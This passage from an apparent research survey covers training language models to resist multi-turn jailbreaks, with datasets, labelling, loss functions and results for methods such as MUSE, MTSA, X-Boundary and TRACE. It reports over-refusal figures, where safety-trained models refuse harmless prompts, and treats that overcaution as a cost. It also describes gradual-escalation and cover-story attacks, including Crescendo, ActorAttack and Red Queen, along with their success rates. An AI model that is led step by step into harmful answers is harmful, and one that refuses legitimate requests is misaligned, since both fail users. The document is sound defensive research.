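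The conversation about the former partner would produce six examples. The first four would teach the model to answer, and the last two would teach it to refuse. Training the model to answer the early turns of an attack should discourage it from refusing at the first sensitive word.

The corpus starts with 4,000 harmful conversations covering the 300 goals. Five attack methods (Crescendo, ActorAttack, Chain-of-Attacks, ICON and X-Teaming) produced them, using three pairings of attacking and target models. The researchers added 2,400 conversations on ordinary subjects and 600 on sensitive but harmless ones. The training portion has about 4,900 conversations, which yield 12,500 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 5,700 for reinforcement learning, or 18,200 in total.

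**Labelling the turns.** A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled every example. It noted signs of manipulation, considered both a harmless and a hostile reading of the conversation, and gave a score from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 mean the model being trained should answer in full, 3 means it should answer with limits, and 4 and 5 mean it should decline.

The line between 3 and 4 determines where the model learns to stop. A turn gets at least a 4 if a normal, helpful answer to the current message would itself contain harmful material. This rule mostly matches the closure turn, but the last missing piece of a plan can be quite innocuous by itself, so a labeller who follows the rule literally might give that turn a 3.

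**Replacing the replies.** Only a "decline" label triggers a new reply, so a turn with a score of 3 keeps the target model's original reply, even if that was a full answer. The training example may then pair a label for a limited answer with a reply that doesn't observe those limits. The reinforcement learning stage might correct this, since it rewards a limited answer at such turns.

Developers also have to decide what conversation history to include in later examples. Suppose the model gave a harmful answer at turn 5. Keeping that answer in the history for turn 6 teaches the model to stop even after it has given a harmful answer, which is a useful skill. Replacing the answer with a refusal makes the history cleaner, but the user's next message then responds to an answer that is no longer there.

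Preference optimisation also needs harmful replies, to serve as the worse reply in each pair. SafeMTData supplies only refusals, but *X-Boundary* (2025) describes sending the dataset's questions to a DeepSeek model and using a classifier to pick out the harmful answers.

### Matching the harmless conversations

The harmless conversations teach the model what it should keep answering. They must resemble the harmful ones in topic, form and depth, or the model can distinguish the two groups by something unrelated to harm.

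Suppose 90% of the harmful conversations in a balanced dataset run to five turns or more, and only 10% of the harmless ones do. A model that refuses whenever a conversation reaches turn 5 would classify 90% of the conversations correctly without using their content. Training rewards correct classifications whatever rule produces them, so the model may learn to treat long conversations as dangerous.

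More generally, let $f$ be any feature of a conversation, such as its length, and let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that are harmful. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid f) = \frac{\pi\, P(f \mid \text{harmful})}{\pi\, P(f \mid \text{harmful}) + (1-\pi)\, P(f \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Matching aims to make the feature equally common in both groups. The right-hand side then reduces to $\pi$, so $f$ doesn't help the model predict which group a conversation belongs to. Matching must also balance combinations of features. Otherwise, a model could learn that long conversations about chemistry are harmful even if length and chemistry are each balanced.

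In existing training sets, the harmless conversations match the harmful ones in only some features. Ma and colleagues chose harmless conversations from UltraChat, a general collection of dialogues, to resemble their attacks in surface form and depth, but their selection procedure does not balance topics. This may partly explain why their trained Llama model refused about twice as many harmless prompts as the original did in one test, although a stricter decision rule could have the same effect.

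*TRACE* includes 600 sensitive conversations built from prompts that sound risky but deserve an answer. A model wrote up to three earlier turns leading up to each prompt. The resulting conversations are harmless but escalate like attacks, so escalation alone is no longer a reliable sign of harm. The researchers added them at the reinforcement learning stage, during which full answers to harmless but alarming prompts rose from 85.8% to 93.0%. The rewards also changed the model during this stage, so the gain can't be attributed to the new conversations alone. At four turns or fewer, the conversations are also too short to balance the longest attacks.

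*MTMCS-Bench* is the clearest example of matching, though it is a test set. It consists of pairs of three-turn dialogues about the same image, in which one user has a harmful aim and the other doesn't. In one type of pair, only the third turn differs. For example, given a picture of people near a cliff edge, one user ends by asking where the rock might give way and the other ends by asking about safety equipment. In the other type, only the first turn differs. One user opens by expressing a wish to hurt somebody, and the other opens by asking about precautions.

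A model trained on only the first type could ignore everything except the last message, and one trained on only the second could respond based on the opening alone. Training on both removes these shortcuts. The model also can't rely on topic or length, because the image and most of the words are the same within each pair.

The two dialogues still differ in only one message, so a model can succeed by finding that message without considering how the steps combine. A stricter set would pair each of two openings with each of two endings, chosen so that only one of the four combinations was harmful. The model would then need both the opening and the ending to identify the harmful dialogue.

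Models wrote the *MTMCS-Bench* dialogues, and people checked them. The researchers also discarded dialogues in which any single turn was unsafe by itself, so that the risk had to come from the context. It is unclear how this filter applied to the second type of dialogue, where the opening message states the harmful aim.

### Choosing the proportions

Ma and colleagues varied the ratio of harmful to harmless conversations while training Llama-3.1-8B. Safety against automated attacks was close to its maximum at every ratio. Extra harmful conversations made the model more robust to the human-written attacks in MHJ, but also made over-refusal and the quality of its answers much worse. Extra harmless conversations reduced over-refusal only slightly. The researchers settled on equal amounts of each.

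Adding more harmless conversations had only a weak effect, which is consistent with the argument about matching. A model that already answers everyday questions has little to learn from more of them, and would learn more from harmless conversations it is inclined to refuse. This is an interpretation, because the experiment varied the amount of data but not how well it was matched.

Other projects have chosen different proportions. *X-Boundary* follows Ren and colleagues in using one part multi-turn safety data to two parts ordinary instruction data, while Rahman and colleagues use two parts safety data to one part general data. The general data is meant to preserve the model's other abilities, but it doesn't always do so. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, which used the same ratio for both safety datasets, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems dropped from 70% to 33%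 with SafeMTData but only to 63% with XGuard-Train.

Adding general preference data can also weaken the safety training. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on their preference pairs alone, the attack success rate fell from 37.9% to 1.3%. When they mixed in about as many pairs from a general preference dataset, it fell only to 26.0%. They suggest that the general pairs reflect the annotators' own intuitions and so conflict with the more consistent safety pairs.

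The share of refusals among the preferred replies seems to matter too. Ma and colleagues tried to reproduce MUSE, an earlier preference method, on Qwen3-8B. The model hardly changed when they trained it on a mixed dataset in which 32% of the preferred replies were refusals. It improved only after they switched to a dataset in which 89% were refusals.

### Checking the data before training

Developers can find several faults before they spend anything on training, and these faults are much harder to diagnose afterwards.

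HarmBench is so widely used that its goals appear in both training and test sets. MHJ draws on these goals, so a developer who trains a model on MHJ can no longer trust the model's HarmBench score. SafeMTData's goals were filtered to avoid this overlap. Checks for overlap should compare goals by meaning, because a search for identical text misses the same goal written in different words.

Attack styles from the test set can leak into the training data as well. Two of the five attack families that Ma and colleagues trained on, Echoing and Hidden Intention Streamline, are tactics from the list that Li and colleagues published with MHJ. MHJ's conversations are therefore new to the model but include some tactics it was trained on, although Ma and colleagues present MHJ as a test of attack mechanisms absent from their training data.

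A judge usually labels which replies are harmful, and judges often get the labels wrong. Jiang and colleagues checked 100 replies by hand and found that GPT-4o, using an existing set of instructions, had missed 72% of the harmful ones. Many replies carried a warning that the content was fictional, which seems to have misled it. New instructions cut the misses to 6%. In Rahman and colleagues' data, GPT-4o agreed with HarmBench's own classifier 84.5% of the time and with Llama Guard 69.1% of the time.

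The judge's errors do more damage in training data than in a test. A harmful reply that the judge misses stays in the data, and the model learns to imitate it. When the judge flags a harmless reply, the model learns to refuse a reasonable question.

The remedy is to have people label a sample. For *TRACE*, two graduate students independently labelled 200 examples. Their agreement on which action to take was 0.92 with each other and 0.82 and 0.81 with Claude, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are good, but 75 of the examples came from benign conversations, and many of those were presumably easy. The researchers attribute the lower agreement with Claude to small differences in score that cross a boundary, such as a 3 versus a 4. The model is supposed to stop at that boundary, so it would help to check extra examples there.

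Each attack method leaves its own traces, and the model may learn these if one method dominates the training data. In the labels for *TRACE*, most Crescendo conversations use research or study as a pretext, and the same pretext is common in ICON and Chain-of-Attacks. If few of the harmless conversations involve students or researchers, the model may learn to treat any mention of a thesis as a sign of harm. Counting how often each sign appears in the harmful and harmless groups would reveal such imbalances. Another quick check is to train a simple classifier on features such as message length and single words. If it can separate the groups, the model can use the same features to do so.

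Ma and colleagues randomly assign each training goal to one of their five attack families to keep any one family from dominating. Developers who split conversations into turns should also count the resulting examples from each family. In the *TRACE* tests, a Crescendo conversation can last ten turns while an ICON attack has three, so equal numbers of conversations could give Crescendo more than three times as many examples.

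## Training on example replies and preferences, with and without conversations

Developers can use a labelled conversation to train a model either to imitate the safe reply at a given turn or to prefer that reply to a harmful one. Both methods are older than the multi-turn problem and need almost no new mathematics for conversations, because the only change is that the input is the conversation so far instead of one message. The harder questions are which turns to train on and whether the training data needs to contain conversations at all.

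### Imitating the safe reply

In supervised fine-tuning on conversations, each example consists of a history $h_t$ and a safe reply $a_t^*$. Hu and colleagues use this method for the first stage of their training. Written out token by token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k \log \pi_\theta\!\left(a^*_{t,k} \mid h_t,\, a^*_{t,<k}\right)$$

where $a^*_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the safe reply and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples.

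The sum covers only the tokens of the reply at turn $t$. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies affect the prediction, but the loss doesn't include their tokens. In the conversation about the former partner, the input for turn 5 would be the first four questions and answers plus the fifth question, and the loss would cover only the reply that withholds the location.

This restriction matters most when a developer has kept a harmful answer in the conversation history. If the loss covered all the model's replies, training would teach the model to give the harmful answer as well as to stop after it.

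### Preferring one reply to another

The usual form of preference optimisation is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. A preference pair at turn $t$ contains one history and two possible next replies, a better one $a_t^+$ and a worse one $a_t^-$. At turn 5 of the example, $a_t^+$ might explain how a court can pass on documents, and $a_t^-$ might name the town. Everything before the two replies is identical, so the pair isolates a single decision. The loss is

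$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+ \mid h_t)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^- \mid h_t)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change.

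At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the log-probability of the better reply by 5 and lowers that of the worse reply by 5, the bracket becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Further changes in the same direction reduce the loss by less and less.

### Which turns go into the pairs

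Jiang and colleagues built a preference set, Red Queen Guard, from their 40 stories. Every pair of replies in it comes at the end of a conversation. For each combination of a story and one of 14 categories of harm, they took 20 conversations in which a model had given a harmful answer and had Llama-3.1-405B write a safe alternative. This produced 11,200 pairs.

DPO on these pairs reduced the success rate of attacks that used the same stories to between 0.1% and 1.3% on the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama-3.1. Scores on a reasoning test changed by at most 0.3 points. On an instruction-following test, the 8B model lost about two points, while the larger models held steady or improved. These tests did not measure over-refusal.

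*MUSE* adds pairs from the middle of conversations. Its automated attacker explores a tree of possible messages and simulates many of the resulting conversations to the end. For each message, $N$ is the number of conversations that passed through it, and $Q$ is the number of those that ended with a harmful answer. The turn counts as high-risk when $Q/N$ is above a threshold. For example, if ten conversations pass through a message at turn 3 and six of them end with a harmful answer, the ratio is 0.6.

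The model then rewrites its reply at a high-risk turn. The rewrite becomes the preferred reply in a pair, and the original becomes the rejected one, even if it contains nothing harmful. The researchers train on these pairs with the unchanged DPO loss and call the result MUSE-D.

MUSE-D also trains on the ends of successful attacks, but for these the researchers add the original harmful question to the conversation in plain words. Those pairs teach the model to refuse an explicit request after a long build-up. Only the pairs from the middle turns, where the request still looks harmless, teach it to respond to intent that accumulates over the conversation.

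The researchers built the pairs from attacks on Llama-3-8B and used them to train three models. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench goals.

| Model | Attack | No extra training | DPO | MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | MUSE's own attack | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | ActorAttack | 13.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | MUSE's own attack | 44.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
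| Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE's own attack | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

Most of the improvement on the Llama models comes from ordinary DPO. MUSE-D's one large gain over DPO is against ActorAttack on Qwen2.5-7B, so the case for training on middle turns depends heavily on that result. MUSE-D also scored slightly lower than DPO for conversation quality on all three models.

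A more basic worry is that a turn counts as high-risk because of what an attacker went on to do with the answer, and an innocent user might ask the same question. Training the model away from its usual answer at that point makes it stop before the closure turn. The paper's tests of general ability cover mathematics, science and factual knowledge, so they would not show how much less help innocent users get.

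### Crediting a reply with what follows

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how a reply affects the rest of the conversation instead of sorting turns with a threshold. They argue that training only on the last turn doesn't match how the model is used. The histories in the training data are fixed, but when people use the model, each of its replies changes the history it responds to next.

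In the first round, they take a turn where the model gave a harmful reply, $a_t$, and have the model write a safer one, $a'_t$. The attacker and the model then continue the conversation to its end twice, once from each reply. A reward model scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness, giving $R$ and $R'$. The loss for the pair is

$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a'_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a'_t \mid h_t)}\right) - (R - R')\right]^2$$

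where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model at the start of the round and $\eta$ is a constant that controls how far the model can move.

Unlike DPO, this loss depends on how much better one reply is, not only on which is better. If both conversations end equally well, the loss is smallest when the model's relative preference between the replies doesn't change. The bigger the gap between the endings, the more that preference has to shift for the loss to reach zero. The drawback is that $R - R'$ comes from one ending per reply, and a conversation can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the reply at turn $t$.

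Guo and colleagues ran three rounds and retrained the attacker in each, so the model faced stronger attacks as it improved. Against the final attacker, the success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5% for Zephyr-7B and from 50.5% to 24.0% for Llama-2-7B. They also tested Zephyr-7B on two held-out attacks. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and Red Queen's from 57.5% to 19.5%. These results on unfamiliar attacks are better than those from most of the datasets in the previous section, though the models are small and now old.

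It is unclear how much of this comes from crediting replies with later outcomes. Guo and colleagues compare their loss with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO only by how often a judge preferred each trained model to the original. The repeated rounds and the improving attacker may explain much of the drop in attack success. Guo and colleagues also give conflicting figures for over-refusal. Zephyr-7B's error score on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, falls from 0.283 to 0.231, but in the text they describe a 5.62% increase in wrongful refusals. Their method uses 2,158 tokens, a modest increase of about 20% over the 1,792 for training on the last turn alone.

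### Separating internal representations

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO adjust the probabilities of replies, while *X-Boundary* adjusts the model's *representations*, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. *X-Boundary* found that after ordinary safety training, the representations of some alarming but harmless questions still overlapped with those of harmful ones. Suppressing the harmful representations therefore also affects the harmless ones, which would explain why safety training so often causes over-refusal.

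Let $R_\theta(x)$ be the representation of a text in the model during training and $R_0(x)$ its representation in the original model. The first of three losses erases harmful answers, written $x^h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \mathbb{E}\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(R_\theta(x^h), R_0(x^h))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss therefore reaches zero once the representation of a harmful answer no longer resembles the original.

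The second loss keeps refusals, $x^r$, apart from good answers to borderline questions, $x^b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(R_\theta(x^r), R_0(x^b))\big)$$

It uses refusals because the erased representations of harmful answers mostly end up near them. The third loss, $\mathcal{L}_r = \mathbb{E}\,\|R_\theta(x) - R_0(x)\|_2$, keeps the representations of ordinary answers, borderline answers and existing refusals close to their original values. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses, with more weight on erasing and separating at first and a later shift towards preservation.

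The researchers compared this method with others, using attack conversations from SafeMTData for each. The table shows attack success averaged over ActorAttack, Red Queen and Crescendo, and over-refusal averaged over four sets of harmless prompts.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 9.4% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
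| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 37.2% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| DPO | 12.2% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| X-Boundary | 9.2% | 14.8% | 13.7% | 11.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning stopped about as many attacks as X-Boundary, but it made Qwen2.5-7B refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts, which few developers would accept. X-Boundary's advantage is large, although some of it may come from its borderline training examples rather than from working on representations. SafeMTData also comes from ActorAttack, so the training data resembled one of the three attacks used in testing. The ranking of methods also depends on the model. When Ma and colleagues trained models with these methods on the same conversations, X-Boundary was the safest method on Llama-3.1-8B but was less safe than DPO on Qwen3-8B.

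### Training without any conversations

In 2026, Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues dropped the assumption, shared by all the work described so far, that a model has to see conversations in training to behave well in them. Their method, TRACE, is unrelated to the *TRACE* that trains a model to choose among three actions. They reason that a conversation dataset covers only the attack strategies in it, but very different conversations can lead to much the same harmful answer. If training removes that answer, it may not matter which conversation leads to it.

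The token-level method of Li et al. uses 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a harmful one. The safe replies have a median length of 14 words, and only 222 are distinct.

With so little data, the method depends on directing the training to the right tokens. Fengpeng Li and colleagues show why a loss on whole replies can miss those tokens and leave the alignment shallow. Suppose a harmful answer starts with a word the model uses half the time. Training can cut the probability of that word to 1%, which improves the log-ratio for the whole answer by about 3.9. But if a conversation leads the model to start with that word anyway, the rest of the answer is as likely as before.

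**Weighting the safe reply.** The researchers use a second copy of the original model, one from which the internal direction that drives refusal has been removed. For each token $y_j$ of the safe reply, they compute

$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j) - \log \pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\pi_{\text{abl}}$ is the altered copy, and both receive the request and the earlier tokens. A large $r_j$ marks a token that the model produces because it is refusing.

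Scoring tokens separately would undervalue the first words of a refusal, which may look unremarkable but lead to the rest. The method therefore works backwards from the end of the reply and adds a share of the later scores to each token:

$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}$$

A reply might begin "I cannot", with scores of 1 for "I", 1.5 for "cannot" and 0 for everything after. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "cannot" still gets 1.5 but "I" gets $1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.75$, so the opening word now counts for more than the word that expresses the refusal.

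The method compares each $G_j$ with the median for that reply and converts the difference into a weight. In full-model training, this step limits the weights to between about 0.46 and 1.54. Smaller adjustments follow, including one that gives less weight to predictable tokens. The method then multiplies each term of the ordinary supervised loss by its weight.

**Erasing the harmful reply.** The method selects up to ten tokens in the harmful reply whose probability has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. Pushing down only those exact tokens could leave synonyms just as likely, so at each selected position the method also includes the ten tokens that currently have the highest probability under the model. It then builds a target distribution for that position. Half of the probability goes to the token in the harmful reply, and the other half is spread over the whole group, including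 that token, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Training makes the model's predictions fit this target less well.

The erasure is crude. The method has no labels marking which words are harmful, so the group can include safe ones. Fengpeng Li and colleagues also show that when the group holds more than half of the total probability, a training step can raise the probability of some of the alternatives instead of lowering it.

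This method protects a model's general abilities by adding a penalty proportional to the size of the training gradient, which discourages abrupt changes, whereas other methods mix in ordinary data. It estimates the effect of the penalty by computing a second gradient at a short distance $\xi$ that the developer chooses.

### A bound on risk over the whole conversation

Fengpeng Li and colleagues also derive conditions under which training on single requests must limit harm in conversations. They define trajectory risk, $\mathcal{R}_T$, as the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation of $T$ turns, and prove that for the trained model

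$$\mathcal{R}_T \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right] B + L$$

At any point in a reply, a model gives some total probability to next tokens that would be unsafe there. $B$ adds up these probabilities for the original model, over all the points that the trained model reaches when someone attacks it. The other terms describe how training changes them:

- $\Delta$ is the amount of suppression on the training data. At the relevant points in the harmful training replies, the unsafe probability has fallen to at most $e^{-\Delta}$ of its original value.
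- $\rho$ is the share of $B$ at points in the conversation that have a counterpart in the training data, meaning a suppressed point in a harmful reply to a request with the same intent.
- $\varepsilon$ allows for the difference between a point and its counterpart. After training, the unsafe probability in the conversation may be up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times that of the counterpart. Before training, the counterpart's may be up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times that in the conversation.
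- $L$ is leakage, the total increase in unsafe probability at points with no such counterpart.

The proof uses three comparisons for each covered point. In the trained model, moving from the conversation to its counterpart introduces a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Training multiplies the counterpart's probability by at most $e^{-\Delta}$. Moving back to the conversation in the original model introduces another factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Training therefore multiplies the covered share of $B$ by at most $e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}$, and the rest of $B$ grows by no more than the leakage.

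With $\rho = 0.8$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the exponent is $-1$ and $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37. The bracket is then $1 - 0.8 \times 0.63$, so the risk is at most about $0.49B + L$. If $\varepsilon$ were 1, the exponent would be zero and the bound would give no reduction. Even unlimited suppression could not bring the bracket below 0.2, because a fifth of $B$ has no counterpart in training.

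The bound describes what successful transfer would require, but it doesn't show that transfer happened. The researchers don't estimate any of its terms for their trained models, and minimising their loss doesn't guarantee any particular $\Delta$. $B$ is calculated on the conversations that the trained model ends up in, so it isn't the original model's own risk. $B$ also adds up probabilities over many tokens, so it can exceed the number of turns. If $B$ were 12 in a five-turn conversation, the example would allow up to 5.9 unsafe replies, which is more than the total number of replies.

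The argument depends mostly on the assumption about $\varepsilon$, which is that harmful text is nearly as unlikely in a conversation as after a direct request. Multi-turn attacks work because this is often false. The assumption is most plausible well into a harmful answer, where the preceding sentences look similar whatever led to them. It is much less plausible at the first word of the reply, where the whole conversation makes the model more likely to help.

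### Does single-request training transfer?

The experimental results are stronger than the theory. Fengpeng Li and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters against seven multi-turn attacks. Their method had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. Its average was 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for W-DOOR, an earlier token-weighting method trained on the same 400 requests. Even with the best earlier method chosen for each model, the average was 51.88%. The X-Teaming attack still succeeded against the new method 54% of the time on average.

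The weighting contributes most to lowering attack success. On Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success was 27.1% with the full method, 50.4% without the weighting and 34.9% without the erasure. Scoring each token only by its own $r_j$, without looking ahead, gave 43.6%.

Over-refusal is the main cost. The researchers measured it on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

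| Training | Average multi-turn attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 5.5% |
| W-DOOR | 59.3% | 11.8% |
| Token-level method, $\xi = 0.01$ | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| Token-level method, $\xi = 0.05$ (default) | 27.1% | 17.2% |
| Token-level method, $\xi = 0.1$ | 25.6% | 22.9% |
| Token-level method, $\xi = 0.2$ | 23.6% | 47.5% |

The penalty is meant to keep the model useful, but the model refuses far more as the radius grows. From the smallest radius to the largest, attack success falls by less than 8 points while over-refusal rises by 35. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely change. The result at $\xi = 0.01$ is the best evidence for the method, because it halves attack success with about as much over-refusal as W-DOOR. But XSTest contains only single prompts, so it doesn't measure how the model treats a matched benign conversation.

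The researchers chose their settings on Llama-3.1-8B using the same benchmarks they report, which probably inflates that model's results, though similar settings worked on the other four models. Some of the figures also look like copying errors. The seven attack success rates for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, and six of the seven for W-DOOR on Qwen-3.6-27B match those for W-DOOR on Llama-3.1-8B. The new method's rates don't repeat this way, so its low attack success is more believable than the exact size of its lead.

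The same experiments are good evidence that ordinary training on single requests does not transfer to multi-turn attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, five of the seven earlier methods made the model more vulnerable to them. On Qwen-3.6-27B, all seven did, raising the average from 47.1% to between 54.7% and 59.4%.

X-Boundary shows the contrast most clearly. Training with it on conversations cut ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 58.5% to 16.5%, while training with it on the 400 single requests only lowered the rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 58.2% to 57.3%. The comparison isn't clean, because the models, judges and amounts of data also differ, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

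Guo and colleagues found a similar result when they compared their method with MART, which also alternates between training an attacker and a defender but uses single messages. Their attacks succeeded 48.5% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with MART, compared with 23.5% when it was trained with their method. The attacks came from their own attacker, which gives their method an advantage in this comparison.

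Single messages may still teach a model some of what conversations do. Jiang and colleagues separated the effect of their cover stories from that of using several turns. GPT-4o complied with 0.6% of direct requests and 0.9% of direct requests repeated over three turns. It complied with 64.7% when a single message contained the cover story, and with 87.6% when the story unfolded over three turns. Hiding the intent therefore mattered more for GPT-4o than spreading it over several turns. The turns mattered more for Llama-3-70B, raising the rate from 20.4% to 52.4%. Single messages with well-hidden intent might therefore be better training data than the openly harmful requests that Fengpeng Li and colleagues used.

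The most useful missing experiment is to train with the token-level method on conversations as well as on single requests, using the same number of examples. Until then, the evidence suggests that a developer can make a model much less likely to produce recognisably harmful answers without showing it any conversations, but not by training on single requests with standard losses.

This should help least when the final answer is harmless by itself. In the running example, the name of a town is dangerous only because of what the user revealed in the previous four turns. A dataset of isolated requests has no earlier turns for the model to learn from, and it would make no sense to erase the names of towns from the model's knowledge.

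## Training the model to judge the conversation before it replies

The methods described so far train the model's reply and leave its judgement of the user implicit. Some newer methods train the model to write down a judgement of the conversation first and then reply. If $s_t$ is the written judgement at turn $t$, the probability of the whole output is

$$\pi_\theta(s_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_\theta(s_t \mid h_t)\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, s_t)$$

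This could help because, as the last factor shows, the model's reply depends on the judgement it has already written. If the model has just written that the user seems to be looking for someone who has cut off contact, it is less likely to name the town. Developers can also check the written judgement, so training can reward the model for reading the conversation correctly as well as for the reply.

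Two methods from 2026 take different approaches to training a model to judge the conversation before it replies. In TRACE, the model writes a detailed assessment, and every turn in the training data has its own label. Ma and colleagues have the model write an assessment of just two short lines, and they reward only the last turn.

### Weighing two readings of the user

At each turn, a model trained with TRACE writes an assessment that the user doesn't see. The model first lists signs of manipulation from a fixed set of 11 and notes the turns where they appear. The set includes emotional pressure, claims of authority, research as a pretext, gradual escalation, and splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. *TRACE* instructs the model to mark a sign only if the sequence of turns supports it, and never just because the topic is sensitive.

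The model then writes the strongest case for a harmless reading of the conversation and the strongest case for a hostile one, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. The scores are independent, so both might be 6 when the evidence supports both readings, or 2 when there is hardly any evidence. A single probability of harm would be about the same in either case. The researchers took this approach from the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique for intelligence analysts. They hope it will keep the model from settling on a verdict and then justifying it.

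The model then gives a risk score on the same scale as the training labels, and the score determines the action: allow at 1 or 2, caution at 3, and decline at 4 or 5. Intent that builds up over several turns matters most in choosing between 2 and 3. A turn gets at least a 3 if the turns together show a harmful direction that no single turn would suggest.

At turn 5 of the conversation about the former partner, the model might note gradual escalation, score the harmless reading 4 and the hostile reading 7, give a risk score of 4, and decline. For the user with the debt, it might find no signs of manipulation, score the harmless reading 9 and the hostile reading 2, and answer in full.

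The published examples show how subtle these judgements can be. In one, the conversation moves from household cleaning products to marketing aimed at children, and then to an advertisement that emphasizes a new product's tasty scent. The model scored the readings 4 and 7 and declined. The attacker did have a harmful goal, but someone advertising children's toothpaste could send much the same final request.

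### Rewarding the assessment and the reply

TRACE trains the model in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the assessment and the reply together, so the loss covers the tokens of both. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes eight outputs for each stored conversation, and each output receives a reward with three weighted parts.

The risk score has a weight of 0.3. A correct score gets a reward of 1, a score one point too high gets −0.2, and a score one point too low gets −0.4. Anything further off gets −1.

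The signs of manipulation count for 0.2. If the label lists $n$ signs, the reward is

$$R_{\text{cue}} = \frac{\text{correct} - 0.5\,(\text{missed} + \text{invented})}{n}$$

with a minimum of −1. If the label lists none, the model earns 1 for finding none and loses 0.5 for each one it invents, again with a minimum of −1.

The model's behaviour counts for 0.5, according to

$$R_{\text{con}} = 0.8\,R_{\text{reply}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{match}}$$

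$R_{\text{match}}$ is 1 if the model's stated action follows from its own risk score, and −1 if it doesn't. For $R_{\text{reply}}$, a small judge decides whether the reply refuses or complies, whether it contains useful information, and how harmful it is. The reward then depends on the correct action for that turn. If the label is "allow" or "caution", a flat refusal earns −1, the same as a harmful answer. If the label is "decline", $R_{\text{reply}}$ is the average of three marks:

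| What the judge assesses | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Refuses | Partly complies | Fully complies |
| Useful information | None | (not used) | Some |
| Harm | None | Borderline | Clear |

**A worked example.** Suppose the correct risk score at turn 5 is 4 and the label lists two signs of manipulation. The model gives a score of 3. It finds one of the signs, misses the other and invents a third. It chooses caution, as its own score requires, and gives a partial answer that the judge considers useful and borderline harmful. The three parts are

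$$R_{\text{risk}} = -0.4$$

$$R_{\text{cue}} = \frac{1 - 0.5\,(1+1)}{2} = 0$$

$$R_{\text{con}} = 0.8 \times \frac{0 - 1 + 0}{3} + 0.2 \times 1 \approx -0.07$$

and the weighted total is

$$0.3 \times (-0.4) + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (-0.07) \approx -0.15$$

Training then subtracts the group's average score from each output's score. If the eight outputs averaged 0.35, this one ends up with −0.50 and becomes less likely. If they averaged −0.45, it ends up with 0.30, and training reinforces it despite its mistakes because the other outputs were worse on average.

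The researchers subtract the average separately for each part of the reward, on the grounds that a combined score can hide differences between outputs. But they also leave out the usual division by the standard deviation, and without it the separate subtraction makes no difference:

$$\sum_k w_k\,(R_k - \bar R_k) = \sum_k w_k R_k - \sum_k w_k \bar R_k$$

The right-hand side is just the weighted total minus its average, so this step can't be the source of any improvement.

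The reward for accurate scoring penalises a score of 3 when the correct score is 4 as much as a score of 1 when the correct score is 2. The first error lets the model answer a request it should decline, while the second doesn't change its action. The behaviour reward has to make up for this.

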